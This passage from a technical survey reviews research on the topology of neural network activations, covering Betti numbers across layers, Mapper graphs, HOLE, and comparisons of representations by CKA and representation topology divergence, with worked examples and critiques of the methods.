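| D-II | Nine solid rings (9, 9, 0) | Nine solid rings, each linked with one from class A (9, 9, 0) | 45,000 | 11,250 |
| D-III | Nine hollow spheres (9, 0, 9) | A larger sphere around each of these and a ball inside it (18, 0, 9) | 37,800 | 9,450 |

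They trained networks with 4 to 10 layers and 6 to 50 units per layer. The activation functions were ReLU, tanh (which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1) and leaky ReLU (which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2). For each architecture, they collected at least 30 networks that classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points.

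At each layer they linked every point to its k nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them. Every link counts as 1, whatever its length, so this distance compensates for layers that stretch some regions and shrink others. They chose k to give the correct number of components at the input, then chose a scale that also gave the correct loops and voids. They used k = 14 for D-I, k = 35 for the other two data sets and a scale of 2.5 for all three. Their general definition joins points up to twice the scale apart, but here the limit is the scale itself. Path lengths are whole numbers, so a scale of 2.5 joins points that are at most two links apart. They kept both settings fixed through all the layers.

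With this distance, β₀ is the number of separate pieces in the nearest-neighbour graph. It depends only on k, not on the scale, because no path connects the pieces. The scale does affect loops. If points form a ring, with each one linked only to the next, the ring counts as a loop only if it has at least seven points. In a smaller ring, connections between points two links apart fill the hole.

### The effects of activation, width and depth

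In the networks trained on D-I, the estimated number of components in class A fell from nine towards one. It fell fastest with ReLU, then leaky ReLU, then tanh, and the tanh networks varied most between training runs. ReLU also reduced the Betti numbers fastest on the other two data sets. The loops in the linked rings of D-II were the hardest features to remove, and with tanh they remained through many layers.

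Width had a smaller effect. On D-I, narrow networks simplified the data sooner than wide ones, and a layer of only three units in the middle of a network caused a large change. On D-II and D-III, networks with 15 and 50 units per layer hardly differed.

Shallower networks simplified the topology mostly in their last few layers. Naitzat and colleagues conclude that early layers mostly change the geometry of the data and later layers change its topology, which would explain why complicated data need deep networks. They also found that shallow networks were harder to train to high accuracy. But they measured only the networks that succeeded, so the experiment does not show that the others failed because they had too few layers to simplify the topology.

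In some tanh networks, the estimated number of components increased from one layer to the next. A continuous layer cannot increase the number of components in the class itself, so at least some of the changes in estimated Betti numbers must come from changes in how the sampled points are spaced.

### Handwritten digits and other real data

For MNIST, Naitzat and colleagues reduced each image to its first 50 principal components and trained networks with ten layers of ten units to distinguish one digit from the other nine. The true topology of a digit is unknown, so they could not calibrate the scale and reported results at three scales instead. The table gives β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for the digit 0 at selected layers, where layer 0 is the input.

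| Activation | Scale | Layer 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 88 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
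| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They read these numbers as an unmistakable reduction in complexity, which is fair at the smallest scale. At the middle scale, the total for tanh falls from 6 to 1, rises to 14 and ends at 4. At the largest scale, the class is already as simple as possible at the input, so a network cannot simplify it further.

The features that disappear seem to be loops and voids. If the distance is again the number of links, as the paper's reference to the earlier method implies, β₀ is the same at all three scales. The total at the input is 1 at the largest scale, so the zeros form a single component before they enter the network. All but one of the 525 features at the smallest scale would then be loops and voids, and all of these are gone by scale 3.5. Researchers usually treat such short-lived features as noise.

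With ReLU, the largest drop on MNIST came in the first layer, which does not fit the idea that early layers change only geometry. That layer also reduces the data from 50 dimensions to 10.

Three smaller data sets, on pulsars, banknotes and faults in electric motors, gave similar results. For genuine banknotes, for example, the ReLU network ended with one component and the tanh network with two.

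### Why tanh might simplify more slowly

Naitzat and colleagues base their explanation on homeomorphisms, which are continuous, one-to-one maps with continuous inverses. A homeomorphism cannot change any Betti number. Tanh is a homeomorphism, but ReLU is not, because it can collapse a whole region to a point. They argue that tanh networks change topology only because computers round numbers. In double precision, the computed value of tanh becomes exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 19. If rounding were the main cause, training the same tanh network at lower precision should make it simplify the data sooner. They suggest this effect as a possible reason why low-precision arithmetic works well in deep learning.

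But a tanh layer can change topology even without rounding, because it applies a weight matrix before the activation function. If the layer has fewer units than the one before it, the matrix must map some different vectors to the same point. This happens in the step from 50 dimensions to 10 on MNIST, and in the final step from 15 units to 2 in many of the synthetic experiments. A square matrix does this only if it is exactly singular, which is unlikely after training. Collapsed dimensions therefore explain changes at layers that narrow, but probably not those between layers of equal width.

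Those changes may not be topological. Suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 form one group and 5, 6 and 7 another, and each point is linked to its two nearest neighbours. Every link stays within a group, so the graph has two components. Tanh moves the six points to about 0, 0.762, 0.964, 0.99991, 0.99999 and 0.999998. The third point's two nearest neighbours are now in the second group, so its links join the two groups into one component. The estimate of β₀ falls from 2 to 1, even though tanh keeps all six points distinct and no rounding is involved.

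Leaky ReLU is another problem for this explanation. It never sends two numbers to the same value, and its inverse is continuous, so it is a homeomorphism like tanh, yet it simplified the data faster. Magai (2023), in *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning*, found a similar pattern when comparing activation functions in ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers. ReLU and ELU were associated with more simplification than tanh and the sigmoid function, although ELU is also one-to-one. Tanh and the sigmoid flatten out at both ends, whereas leaky ReLU and ELU keep growing for positive inputs. This geometric difference fits the results better than whether a function preserves topology.

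ReLU also has no clear theoretical advantage so far in what it can represent. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds on the Betti numbers that ReLU classifiers of a given architecture can produce. It conjectures that the lower bound also holds for sigmoidal activation functions, which include tanh.

One way to separate topology from geometry is to avoid using distances. Beshkov (2025) does this in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides its input space into polyhedra and applies a single affine map on each, so the topology of the data can change only if the map flattens a polyhedron into fewer dimensions or the images of different polyhedra overlap. For a data point in one polyhedron, Beshkov's method uses linear programming to search another polyhedron for a point with the same activation vector.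 It glues all such pairs together in the input space and counts the holes that remain.

With this method, the data simplified much more gradually than in the 2020 experiments, which suggests that some of the rapid simplification seen there came from points crowding together without merging. The method requires a good estimate of the input's topology, and the part of the data inside each polyhedron must be convex. It also takes too much computation for inputs with many dimensions, so the comparison used toy data. To save time, Beshkov skipped pairs of polyhedra that lay more than a set distance apart. Any mergers missed this way would make simplification look slower than it is.

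### Landscapes that do not shrink steadily

Wheeler and colleagues trained 100 ReLU networks, each with ten layers of 15 units and a two-unit output layer, on their own version of D-I. They trained another ten networks, with seven layers each, on MNIST. At several levels of training accuracy, they computed a persistence landscape for every layer and used its norm to measure complexity.

The average norm did not fall steadily with depth in either experiment. The departures from a steady decline grew as training accuracy rose, and the norms tended to grow too. The landscapes differed significantly between accuracy levels in permutation tests, with p-values below 0.02 for every pair compared. Wheeler and colleagues state that their result contradicts the 2020 result.

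The activation function cannot explain the conflict, because Wheeler and colleagues used only ReLU, for which Naitzat and colleagues had found the fastest simplification. More likely, the two groups measured different features. For D-I, Naitzat and colleagues counted the components of the nine discs in 2020, whereas Wheeler and colleagues measured loops in the region around the discs. Components can only merge from layer to layer, but new loops can form, so both trends could occur in the same network.

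They also used different summaries. The landscape norm depends on the cubes of the bar lengths, so one long bar can outweigh many short ones. Suppose a layer's input has nine loops with bars of length 0.1, and the layer closes eight of them and lengthens the ninth bar to 0.3. The layer has simplified the data as measured by the Betti number β₁, which falls from 9 to 1, but has made them more complex as measured by the norm, which rises from 0.027 to 0.047.

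Rescaling can have a similar effect. Wheeler and colleagues divided all distances in a layer by the largest one. If a layer halves the overall width of a class but leaves one hole at its original size, the rescaled bar for that hole becomes twice as long. They also included every scale, whereas the fixed limit of two links leaves out loops that have already closed at that scale.

For MNIST, the two results may not conflict. Naitzat and colleagues examined one digit at a time, whereas Wheeler and colleagues applied local homology to all ten digits together. The features in the later layers' landscapes come from the ten rays along which the digits gather, which appear as nine loops in local homology. A class that has shrunk to a single ray has one component and no holes, as the simplification account predicts. The norm may therefore rise because each class is becoming simpler and more distinct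 from the others.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Later researchers studied larger networks used for images. Convolutional networks, such as VGG and ResNet, usually reduce the image's resolution in deeper layers. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence, where each patch can use information from every other patch.

Magai trained several convolutional networks and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had ten blocks of layers. After every block, Magai computed H0 and H1 for samples of 300 images from one class, added up the lifetimes and averaged the results over classes.

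Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and also treated each class separately. Świder counted every loop and void in the diagram, however short-lived.

| Study | Network | Quantity | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magai | Convolutional, including ResNet | Summed lifetimes | Falls |
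| Magai | Vision transformer | Summed lifetimes | Almost none |
| Świder | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Number of loops and voids | Rises, most steeply in the last stage |
| Świder | VGG19 | Number of loops and voids | Rises early, then levels off |
| Świder | Vision transformer | Number of loops and voids | Rises, then falls in the last blocks |

Magai concludes that topology simplifies gradually in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers. Świder finds no simplification in the ResNets or the vision transformer and agrees with Wheeler and colleagues.

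The two studies thus disagree about ResNets, and the difference between counting bars and adding their lengths does not explain why. Świder found that loops had steady lifetimes through ResNet-50 and longer lifetimes in the later stages of ResNet-18. If both the number of loops and their typical lifetime hold steady or rise, the sum of the lifetimes cannot fall.

Scale is a better candidate. Świder standardised each activation vector, which gives all the vectors in a layer the same length. Magai describes no rescaling between layers, so the sums could fall simply because the whole cloud shrinks. The H0 sum is the length of the minimum spanning tree. Magai interprets its decline as classes becoming more compact, which the average distance between images of the same class would measure more directly.

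A rise in the number of loops is weak evidence that a class has acquired real holes, because most loops in these diagrams die soon after they are born, and randomly scattered points in many dimensions produce such loops too. In the vision transformer, 500 images produced about 500 loops in the middle blocks and about 300 near the end. Random clouds with the same variances along their principal components would provide a baseline for these counts.

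It is also unclear whether architecture explains the vision transformer's unusual pattern. Świder points out that the transformer was the only network in that comparison to start from weights trained on other data, and that it was the most accurate.

Some other results are less sensitive to these choices. Świder found almost identical diagrams for training and test images, using 100 images per class from each set. Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar result in ResNet-18. They drew 50,000 random samples of 150 images and calculated the average H0 lifetime in each. For MNIST, the middle 95% of these averages ran from 1.00 to 1.12 for training images and from 1.00 to 1.11 for test images. For CIFAR-10, the ranges were 1.45 to 1.59 for training images and 1.53 to 1.72 for test images. Lifetimes were longer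 for images unlike the training data.

Datta and colleagues measured only the layer before the output, where they found that training and test images have similar structure. They present this as evidence that topological simplification extends to test data and realistic networks, but their results don't show that earlier layers had more complicated structure.

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-IV*, extend the layer-wise approach to transformers by treating the tokens at each layer as a point cloud. Each point represents part of an input, so the cloud's Betti numbers do not describe the shape of a class.

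### Predictive coding networks

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it. The network repeatedly adjusts all its activities to reduce the prediction errors, rather than computing its answer in one forward pass. It can also run in reverse, fixing a class at the output and searching for an input that fits. This should be harder for a network that discards the differences between parts of a class early on, so the architecture is a useful way to test the drawbacks of simplification.

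*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) reports experiments on the nine discs of D-I, with the same distance, k and scale as in 2020. The researchers trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and activation function, all with eight hidden layers. To summarise when simplification happens, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the number of components lost there:

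average depth = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ),

where Δ(ℓ) is the amount by which β₀ at layer ℓ falls below its lowest value in all earlier layers.

By this measure, predictive coding networks simplified the data an average of 3.6 layers later than ordinary feedforward networks with the same architecture, activation function and accuracy. They were later for every architecture and activation function tested. Larger networks also simplified the data later, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.79 depending on the activation function.

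Architectures that simplified later tended to produce better reconstructions. The rank correlation between average depth and reconstruction error was −0.58. Reconstruction error is the distance from a reconstructed point to the nearest training point of the same class. This correlation fits the idea that merging components destroys information. But network size may explain part of it, because larger networks simplify later and may also reconstruct better for other reasons.

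The formula ignores any rise in β₀. If the estimates at layers 0 to 4 are 9, 3, 9, 9 and 1, it records a loss of six components at layer 1 and two at layer 4, for an average depth of 1.75, even though the estimate at layer 3 is still nine. Real components cannot separate once they have merged, so either the early fall or the later rise must be an error, and the formula always treats the rise as the error. The measure is therefore suited to comparing the timing of simplification, but it cannot test whether simplification is steady.

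The study's MNIST experiments bear on the earlier dispute because they combined parts of both methods. The researchers followed a single digit and counted topological features at a fixed scale, as Naitzat and colleagues had, but divided Euclidean distances by the largest one, as Wheeler and colleagues had. The number of components still fell with depth, so rescaling alone does not reverse the trend. But the result depends on the scale. The researchers focused on 0.2 and 0.3 because smaller scales left the data in fragments at most layers and larger ones connected them almost at once.

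### Common ground and dependence on method

The best-supported finding is that in fully connected networks trained to high accuracy, the sampled points of one class end up in fewer separate groups, or components, than at the input. This holds for nearest-neighbour graphs and for rescaled Euclidean distances, in both feedforward and predictive coding networks. The true number of components can never rise from one layer to the next, so the direction of the trend is less informative than its timing, which varies with the activation function, the width and the type of network.

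Whether loops also decline from layer to layer depends on how they are measured. Their number fell in the 2020 experiments on synthetic data, which counted them at a scale chosen to suit the input. But neither the landscape norms nor the counts of all loops in larger image networks fell steadily. No study has found a steady decline in vision transformers, though the evidence comes from few models and from summaries that are sensitive to scale or noise.

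A direct test would apply both methods to the same activations, for the same class and homology dimension. It should also measure the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance between them. If this ratio falls at the same layers as the Betti numbers, the experiments have detected classes becoming compact and well separated, and a topological description adds little.

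## Visualising activation spaces

Mapper, a method that Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced in 2007, summarises a point cloud as a graph whose nodes are groups of inputs. A researcher can look at the images or words in each group, whereas Betti numbers and landscape norms don't show which inputs make up a component or a loop.

### The Mapper algorithm

Mapper builds the graph in four steps:

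1. A filter function gives every point a number. For activations, this is usually the length of the vector, also called its L2 norm.
2. A set of overlapping intervals covers the range of these numbers.
3. Within each interval, a clustering algorithm groups the points by their distances in the full activation space. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. An edge joins two nodes if their clusters share at least one point.

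A point can belong to two clusters only if it lies where two intervals overlap, so without overlap the graph has no edges.

Most studies of activations use DBSCAN for the clustering, which links points in dense regions and discards isolated ones as outliers. Its two settings are a radius and the minimum number of points within that radius for a region to count as dense.

Mapper can handle far more points than computing H1 can. *Mapper Interactive* (Rathore, Zhou et al., 2020) presents software that builds the graph for a million points in 256 dimensions in about three minutes. Its interface redraws the graph as the user changes the settings.

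For a small example, take 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with one at the top, and use height as the filter. Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart. Suppose the clustering links any two points within 0.6 of each other.

| Interval of heights | Points | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.4 | 5 | Bottom arc |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | 6 | Left arc and right arc, with 3 points each |
| 0.4 to 1 | 5 | Top arc |

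The left arc shares one point with the bottom arc and one with the top arc, and so does the right arc. The graph therefore has four nodes and four edges in a ring, which correctly shows the loop. Changing a single choice can destroy it:

| Change | Resulting graph |
|---|---|
| Intervals that do not overlap (−1 to −0.4, −0.4 to 0.4, 0.4 to 1) | Four nodes, no edges |
| Two wide intervals (−1 to 0.1, −0.1 to 1) | Two nodes, one edge |
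| Clustering distance of 1.8 | Three nodes in a line |
| Distance from the centre as the filter | One node |

The two wide intervals fail even though they overlap. Their arcs meet on both sides of the circle, but Mapper draws only one edge between two nodes, no matter how many places their clusters meet. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) relies on the nerve theorem, which guarantees that the graph and its higher-dimensional counterparts have the right topology if every overlap between pieces can shrink to a point within itself. The arcs overlap in two separate patches, so they don't meet this condition.

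The choice of filter affects which structures in a network's activations appear in the graph. If the filter is the length of the activation vector, which is its distance from the origin, a ring of vectors of equal length would disappear, just as the circle does when the filter is distance from its centre. Structure that runs outwards from the origin shows up well. If each class lies along its own ray from the origin, as Wheeler and colleagues found for MNIST digits, the graph should be a star with one arm per class.

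### Branches and loops in TopoAct

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) applied Mapper to InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took the activation vector at one random position in each of 300 images per class. To interpret a node, they looked at its most common classes, some of its images and a synthetic image, which they made by adjusting random noise until the network's response resembled the node's average activation vector.

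They interpreted a branch, where a chain of nodes splits in two, as a place where the layer separates two kinds of feature. One branch in a middle layer started from a node of 381 vectors, whose top classes were rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. On one side of the branch, the vectors came mostly from photographs of dogs and horses, and the synthetic images resembled legs. On the other side, the photographs included people, and the synthetic images resembled faces. The rugby and elephant photographs at the fork contained both legs and faces. The branch seems to separate parts of objects rather than classes, which is plausible because each vector describes only one position in an image.

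The loops are harder to interpret. Six nodes in another layer formed a ring, and most of their images showed dogs and foxes. Rathore and colleagues matched the nodes to fur, the area around the nose, ears, and eyes, and suggested that loops capture different aspects of one kind of object. But the same body parts could just as well appear along a line. With vector length as the filter, a loop means that two chains of clusters cover the same range of lengths and meet at both ends. A sparse patch in an otherwise solid cloud could also produce a loop, because DBSCAN may split the points on either side of it. Computing H1 for the vectors in the six nodes would help distinguish a real ring from a sparse patch.

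Rathore and colleagues applied Mapper to the language model BERT, using the vectors of 81,857 tokens from 4,780 sentences. In the last layer, a chain of nodes containing "me" and "my" split into a branch for each word. The node for "my" also contained the "me" in "I was riding on me bike", where a dialect speaker uses it to mean "my". This suggests that the vectors reflect a word's role as well as its spelling, although it is a single example. In layer 9, uses of "in" for time and for place fell on different branches. A researcher could test this distinction without Mapper by labelling the two uses and measuring how well a linear classifier separates their vectors.

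### Class branches in ResNet-18

Purvine and colleagues built Mapper graphs of ResNet-18's activations on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using the length of each activation vector as the filter. In the last convolutional layer, nodes with short vectors contained a mix of classes and formed a central region. Branches of longer vectors extended from this region, each dominated by one class. The branches were less distinct in earlier layers.

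Graphs built from one random position in each image were similar to graphs built from all positions. Graphs built from mainly foreground positions showed clear class branches one layer earlier. Graphs built from background positions also showed clear class branches in that earlier layer, and Purvine and colleagues infer that background pixels probably help the network separate classes. Another possible explanation is that background positions carry information about the object, because each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the image.

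The graphs changed little when the researchers added slight noise to the images, but stronger noise made the branches less distinct. For four networks, including InceptionV1 and AlexNet, the graphs of the last layers had similar branches when the input was ImageNet photographs.

To measure the separation, they defined the purity of node i as

αᵢ = 1 / cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the number of classes in the node. A point's purity is the average over the nodes that contain it, and a class's purity is the average over its points. Purity generally rose with depth, and the highest value for any class was a little under 0.6.

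This measure counts classes but ignores their proportions. A node with 999 cats and one dog has a purity of 0.5, the same as a node with 500 of each. Purity also depends on node size, since a node of five points cannot contain all ten classes. The researchers chose a new clustering radius for each layer, which can change node sizes. Shuffling the class labels and recomputing the purity would show how much of the rise comes from node size alone. A simpler alternative is the share of each point's nearest neighbours in its own class, which needs neither a filter nor intervals.

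The filter would also produce a star-shaped graph if classes differed mainly in direction. Short vectors all lie close together near the origin, so they cluster whatever their class, while longer vectors can lie further apart. Plotting the share of same-class neighbours against vector length would test this explanation.

### Retraining on examples from the graph

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial inputs to become harder to fool. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues used Mapper to study the activations of such networks in *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training* (2023). They found that stronger attacks made the inputs harder to distinguish in activation space and lowered accuracy.

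Ballester and colleagues describe two experiments from this work, one with a fully connected network on MNIST and one with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, when the network was trained without adversarial examples, nodes with no dominant class captured parts of the decision boundary. Stronger attacks increased the number of nodes whose inputs the network often misclassified. On CIFAR-10, where the network was overfitting, stronger attacks lowered the average purity of the nodes.

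Zhou and colleagues then tried to use the graphs to improve the networks. They selected misclassified activations from nodes with low accuracy and refined the model with them. Accuracy improved marginally on MNIST and did not change on CIFAR-10. The MNIST gain does not show that Mapper helped, because extra training on misclassified examples might help however one selects them. Showing that Mapper helped would require comparing this gain with the gain from training on an equal number of misclassified examples chosen at random.

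### Following clusters through a multilayer perceptron

Paluzo-Hidalgo uses the network itself as the filter. The method divides the outputs into overlapping pieces, finds the activation vectors in the previous layer that lead to each piece, and splits them into connected groups. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input. Every group leads to exactly one group in the next layer, so the resulting graph shows where groups of inputs merge.

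Finding these groups exactly is usually impractical because most layers have no inverse. The practical version links two points in a layer if they are within a distance limit the user sets for that layer, are already linked in the next layer, and have outputs in the same piece.

One test used two concentric circles, one for each class, and a network with a hidden layer of three sigmoid units. At the input, the method found groups of 150, 147, 2 and 1 points, which merged into two groups at the output. Separate persistence diagrams for each layer showed two prominent loops in both the input and the hidden layer. When Paluzo-Hidalgo tracked the loops between layers, only one seemed to survive, while the other disappeared and a new one formed.

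This change must be an artefact of the sampling, the distance limits or the rule for linking points. Like a tanh layer that does not reduce the dimension, the hidden layer is one-to-one unless its weight matrix is degenerate, so both circles remain closed loops.

The method also suggested that a network with four hidden layers for classifying fetal heart recordings was larger than necessary, because the topological changes all occurred within the first three layers of the analysis. Paluzo-Hidalgo trained a new network with one hidden layer of 32 units and reported an accuracy of 0.96, but gave no accuracy for the original network. Comparing the two networks' accuracies would test more directly whether the extra layers were useful, without requiring any topology.

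### What HOLE adds to hierarchical clustering

*HOLE* uses only H0 and shows how clusters of inputs merge as the distance threshold rises. Its main display is a flow diagram in which coloured bands represent classes and join when their clusters merge. Other views show the clusters on a two-dimensional map and the distances between all pairs of points.

The program chooses which thresholds to highlight by comparing the clusters with the true classes. Its purity measure P differs from that of Purvine and colleagues: it is the share of points that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Homogeneity, H, is the share of points that lie in the largest cluster of their class. The program selects the threshold with the highest value of

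Q = 0.7P + 0.3H.

The main experiment used 200 CIFAR-10 test images, 20 from each class, and a vision transformer with 96% accuracy. Homogeneity stayed near its minimum of 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The number of clusters fell from about 199 to 33. Purity stayed above 0.95 throughout, but this means little in the earlier layers because almost every image there was its own cluster.

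The scoring rule may exaggerate how suddenly the classes separate. If each of the 200 images is on its own, P is 1 and H is 0.05, so Q is 0.715. A threshold with P = 0.8 and H = 0.5 would show considerable class structure but score only 0.71. The program would choose the 200 single images and report a homogeneity of 0.05. A layer can therefore improve gradually while the reported homogeneity stays near its minimum and then jumps. Plotting P and H at every threshold would avoid this problem.

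In another test, the researchers stored the transformer's weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 at layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 at layer 11. They interpret this as damage that mostly doesn't show up in accuracy. But the uncompressed network's homogeneity at these layers was 0.77 and 0.87 in the main experiment, so it varied by 0.06 and 0.02 between experiments. Each average comes from three random samples of images, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the compression.

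*HOLE* acknowledges that its H0 analysis is formally equivalent to single-linkage clustering. It argues that persistence adds a measure of how significant each merger is, but an ordinary clustering tree already shows the distance at which each merger occurs. It also offers several distance measures, as hierarchical clustering can. Its contribution is a set of linked displays that connect the tree to class labels and make layers easier to compare. These displays are useful, and they would work equally well without the language of topology.

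They would also work with other clustering rules. Single linkage can join two large classes if a short chain of points connects them. Average linkage, which merges clusters according to the mean distance between their points, is less sensitive to such chains and would be a useful check.

### How far the pictures count as evidence

Mapper graphs depend on many settings, and the examples in *TopoAct* did not all use the same ones:

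| Structure | Network and layer | Intervals | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs and faces | InceptionV1, layer 4c | 70 | 30% |
| Deer and horses | ResNet-18, last layer | 40 | 20% |
| Cats and frogs | ResNet-18, last layer | 100 | 40% |
| "Me" and "my" | BERT, layer 12 | 80 | 30% |
| "In" for time and for place | BERT, layer 9 | 100 | 30% |
| "After" and "when" | BERT, layer 9 | 80 | 40% |

The two ResNet-18 branches come from the same layer but from graphs with different settings. Each branch would be more convincing if it also appeared in the other graph. Rathore and colleagues provided 54 graphs for InceptionV1 alone, covering nine layers and six combinations of settings. With so many graphs, some branches are likely to look meaningful by chance.

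Rathore and colleagues warn of this risk, noting that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want. They consider choosing the settings automatically an open problem. Existing theory offers some guidance, but it relies on assumptions about the sample's distribution and size that nobody can verify for activations. Researchers usually try a grid of settings and prefer structures that remain stable. Purvine and colleagues also tuned the number of intervals and their overlap by hand, and all their ResNet-18 graphs on CIFAR-10 came from a single trained network.

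The main alternatives plot the points in two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) can hide structure that lies outside the first two components. t-SNE and UMAP try to keep near neighbours together, but the clusters they show can change with the settings and between runs. Mapper and *HOLE* avoid this distortion when forming clusters because they use distances in the full space, but their pictures can still mislead. In a Mapper graph, only the nodes and edges carry topological information, and the angles between branches depend on the drawing program. *HOLE* places its points by PCA, so when the outlines of two clusters overlap on its map, the overlap comes from the projection and the clusters share no points.

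Rathore and colleagues compared the leg and face branches using Mapper, t-SNE and UMAP. The points from the branches were scattered across the t-SNE and UMAP plots, which the researchers present as an advantage of Mapper. But since t-SNE and UMAP aim to preserve neighbourhoods, the scatter could also mean that many of these points are not close neighbours.

PCA of all 300,000 vectors showed no branches either. PCA of only the points in the two branches showed the branches running in different directions. This is weak confirmation, because Mapper had already put those points into different clusters. A better test included about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region, and the branch points still formed distinct clusters. Rathore and colleagues conclude that the branching is not spurious. The test is evidence for the clusters, but two clusters with no fork between them could look much the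 same.

Newer methods make it easier to check whether a structure recurs. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) connects the nodes of two Mapper graphs when they contain the same inputs, and uses these links to find matching regions. *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations* (Zhou, Jenne and colleagues, 2023) defines a numerical distance between graphs. Researchers could use either method to compare graphs of the same inputs made with different settings, or from networks trained with different random seeds.

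They also need to know how often branches appear in data that has no real branching structure. Random points with the same covariance as the activations would provide a baseline for both branches and loop counts.

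## Comparing two representations by their topology

Researchers often want to know whether two layers, two training runs or two models represent the same inputs in similar ways. They cannot compare activation vectors directly, because the layers may have different numbers of units. Even in two runs of the same network, corresponding units may represent different features. Most methods therefore compare relations between inputs, such as which pairs lie close together.

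### Centred kernel alignment

The usual baseline is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each representation, one centres the activation vectors and computes the dot product of every pair. With m inputs, this gives two m × m tables, K and L, whatever the number of units. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, treating each as one long vector:

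CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It does not change if you rotate a cloud or multiply all its vectors by the same number. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the general formula, in which other similarity functions can replace the dot product.

*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA is sensitive to the number of units relative to the number of inputs and can report spurious similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can fail a CKA-based similarity test even if they rank all pairwise distances in the same order, and so agree on every input's nearest neighbours.

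### Different clusters, same diagram

Persistence diagrams don't depend on the order or number of units, but they don't record which input each point came from. Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, object to comparing ordinary barcodes because two point clouds can have the same topological features in different places.

Suppose two models each map four pictures to points on a line. Model A groups them by colour and model B by object.

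| Picture | Position in model A | Position in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0 | 0 |
| Red apple | 1 | 5 |
| Green car | 5 | 1 |
| Green apple | 6 | 6 |

In both models, two pairs merge at scale 1 and the resulting clusters merge at scale 4. Neither cloud has a loop. The persistence diagrams are identical, so every distance between them is zero, even though the models group the inputs differently. CKA detects the difference. After centring, the positions are (−3, −2, 2, 3) and (−3, 2, −2, 3), which gives a CKA of (10/26)², or about 0.15.

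### Representation topology divergence

Representation topology divergence (RTD) keeps track of the inputs by combining the two clouds before computing any topology. For each pair of inputs, the combined graph takes the shorter of the two distances:

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, red apple | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Green car, green apple | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red car, green car | 5 | 1 | 1 |
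| Red apple, green apple | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Red apple, green car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Red car, green apple | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At any scale, the combined graph contains every edge that appears in either model's graph. If the models agree, it has the same topology as both graphs. Otherwise, it connects points or closes loops at a smaller scale than one of those graphs does.

The cross-barcode records these differences. In dimension 1, its bars represent either separate components of model A that the combined graph has already joined, or loops in the combined graph that do not come from loops in A. In the example, two bars start at scale 1, where A has two separate clusters but the combined graph joins all four pictures in a ring. The first bar ends at scale 4, when A's clusters merge. The second ends at the same scale, when the edge between the red apple and the green car enters and fills the ring with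 two triangles.

RTD from A to B is the total length of the bars, here 3 + 3 = 6. RTD from B to A can differ, so researchers usually average the two. Here both are 6.

The cross-barcode is computed by applying ordinary persistent homology to a larger graph that contains two copies of each input. The first copies keep A's distances, the second copies have the combined distances, and the two copies of each input are at distance 0 from each other. An extra point at distance 0 from all the first copies cancels A's own topology, so only the differences remain.

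For real activations, Barannikov and colleagues first divide each model's distances by their 90th percentile. They suggest averaging the result over 10 subsamples of 500 inputs, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

### Tests against CKA

The true similarity of two trained networks is unknown, so a test of a similarity measure needs a substitute for it. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, uses two. The first is the difference between the models' predictions. The second is membership in groups of representations, constructed so that members of the same group should be more alike than members of different groups.

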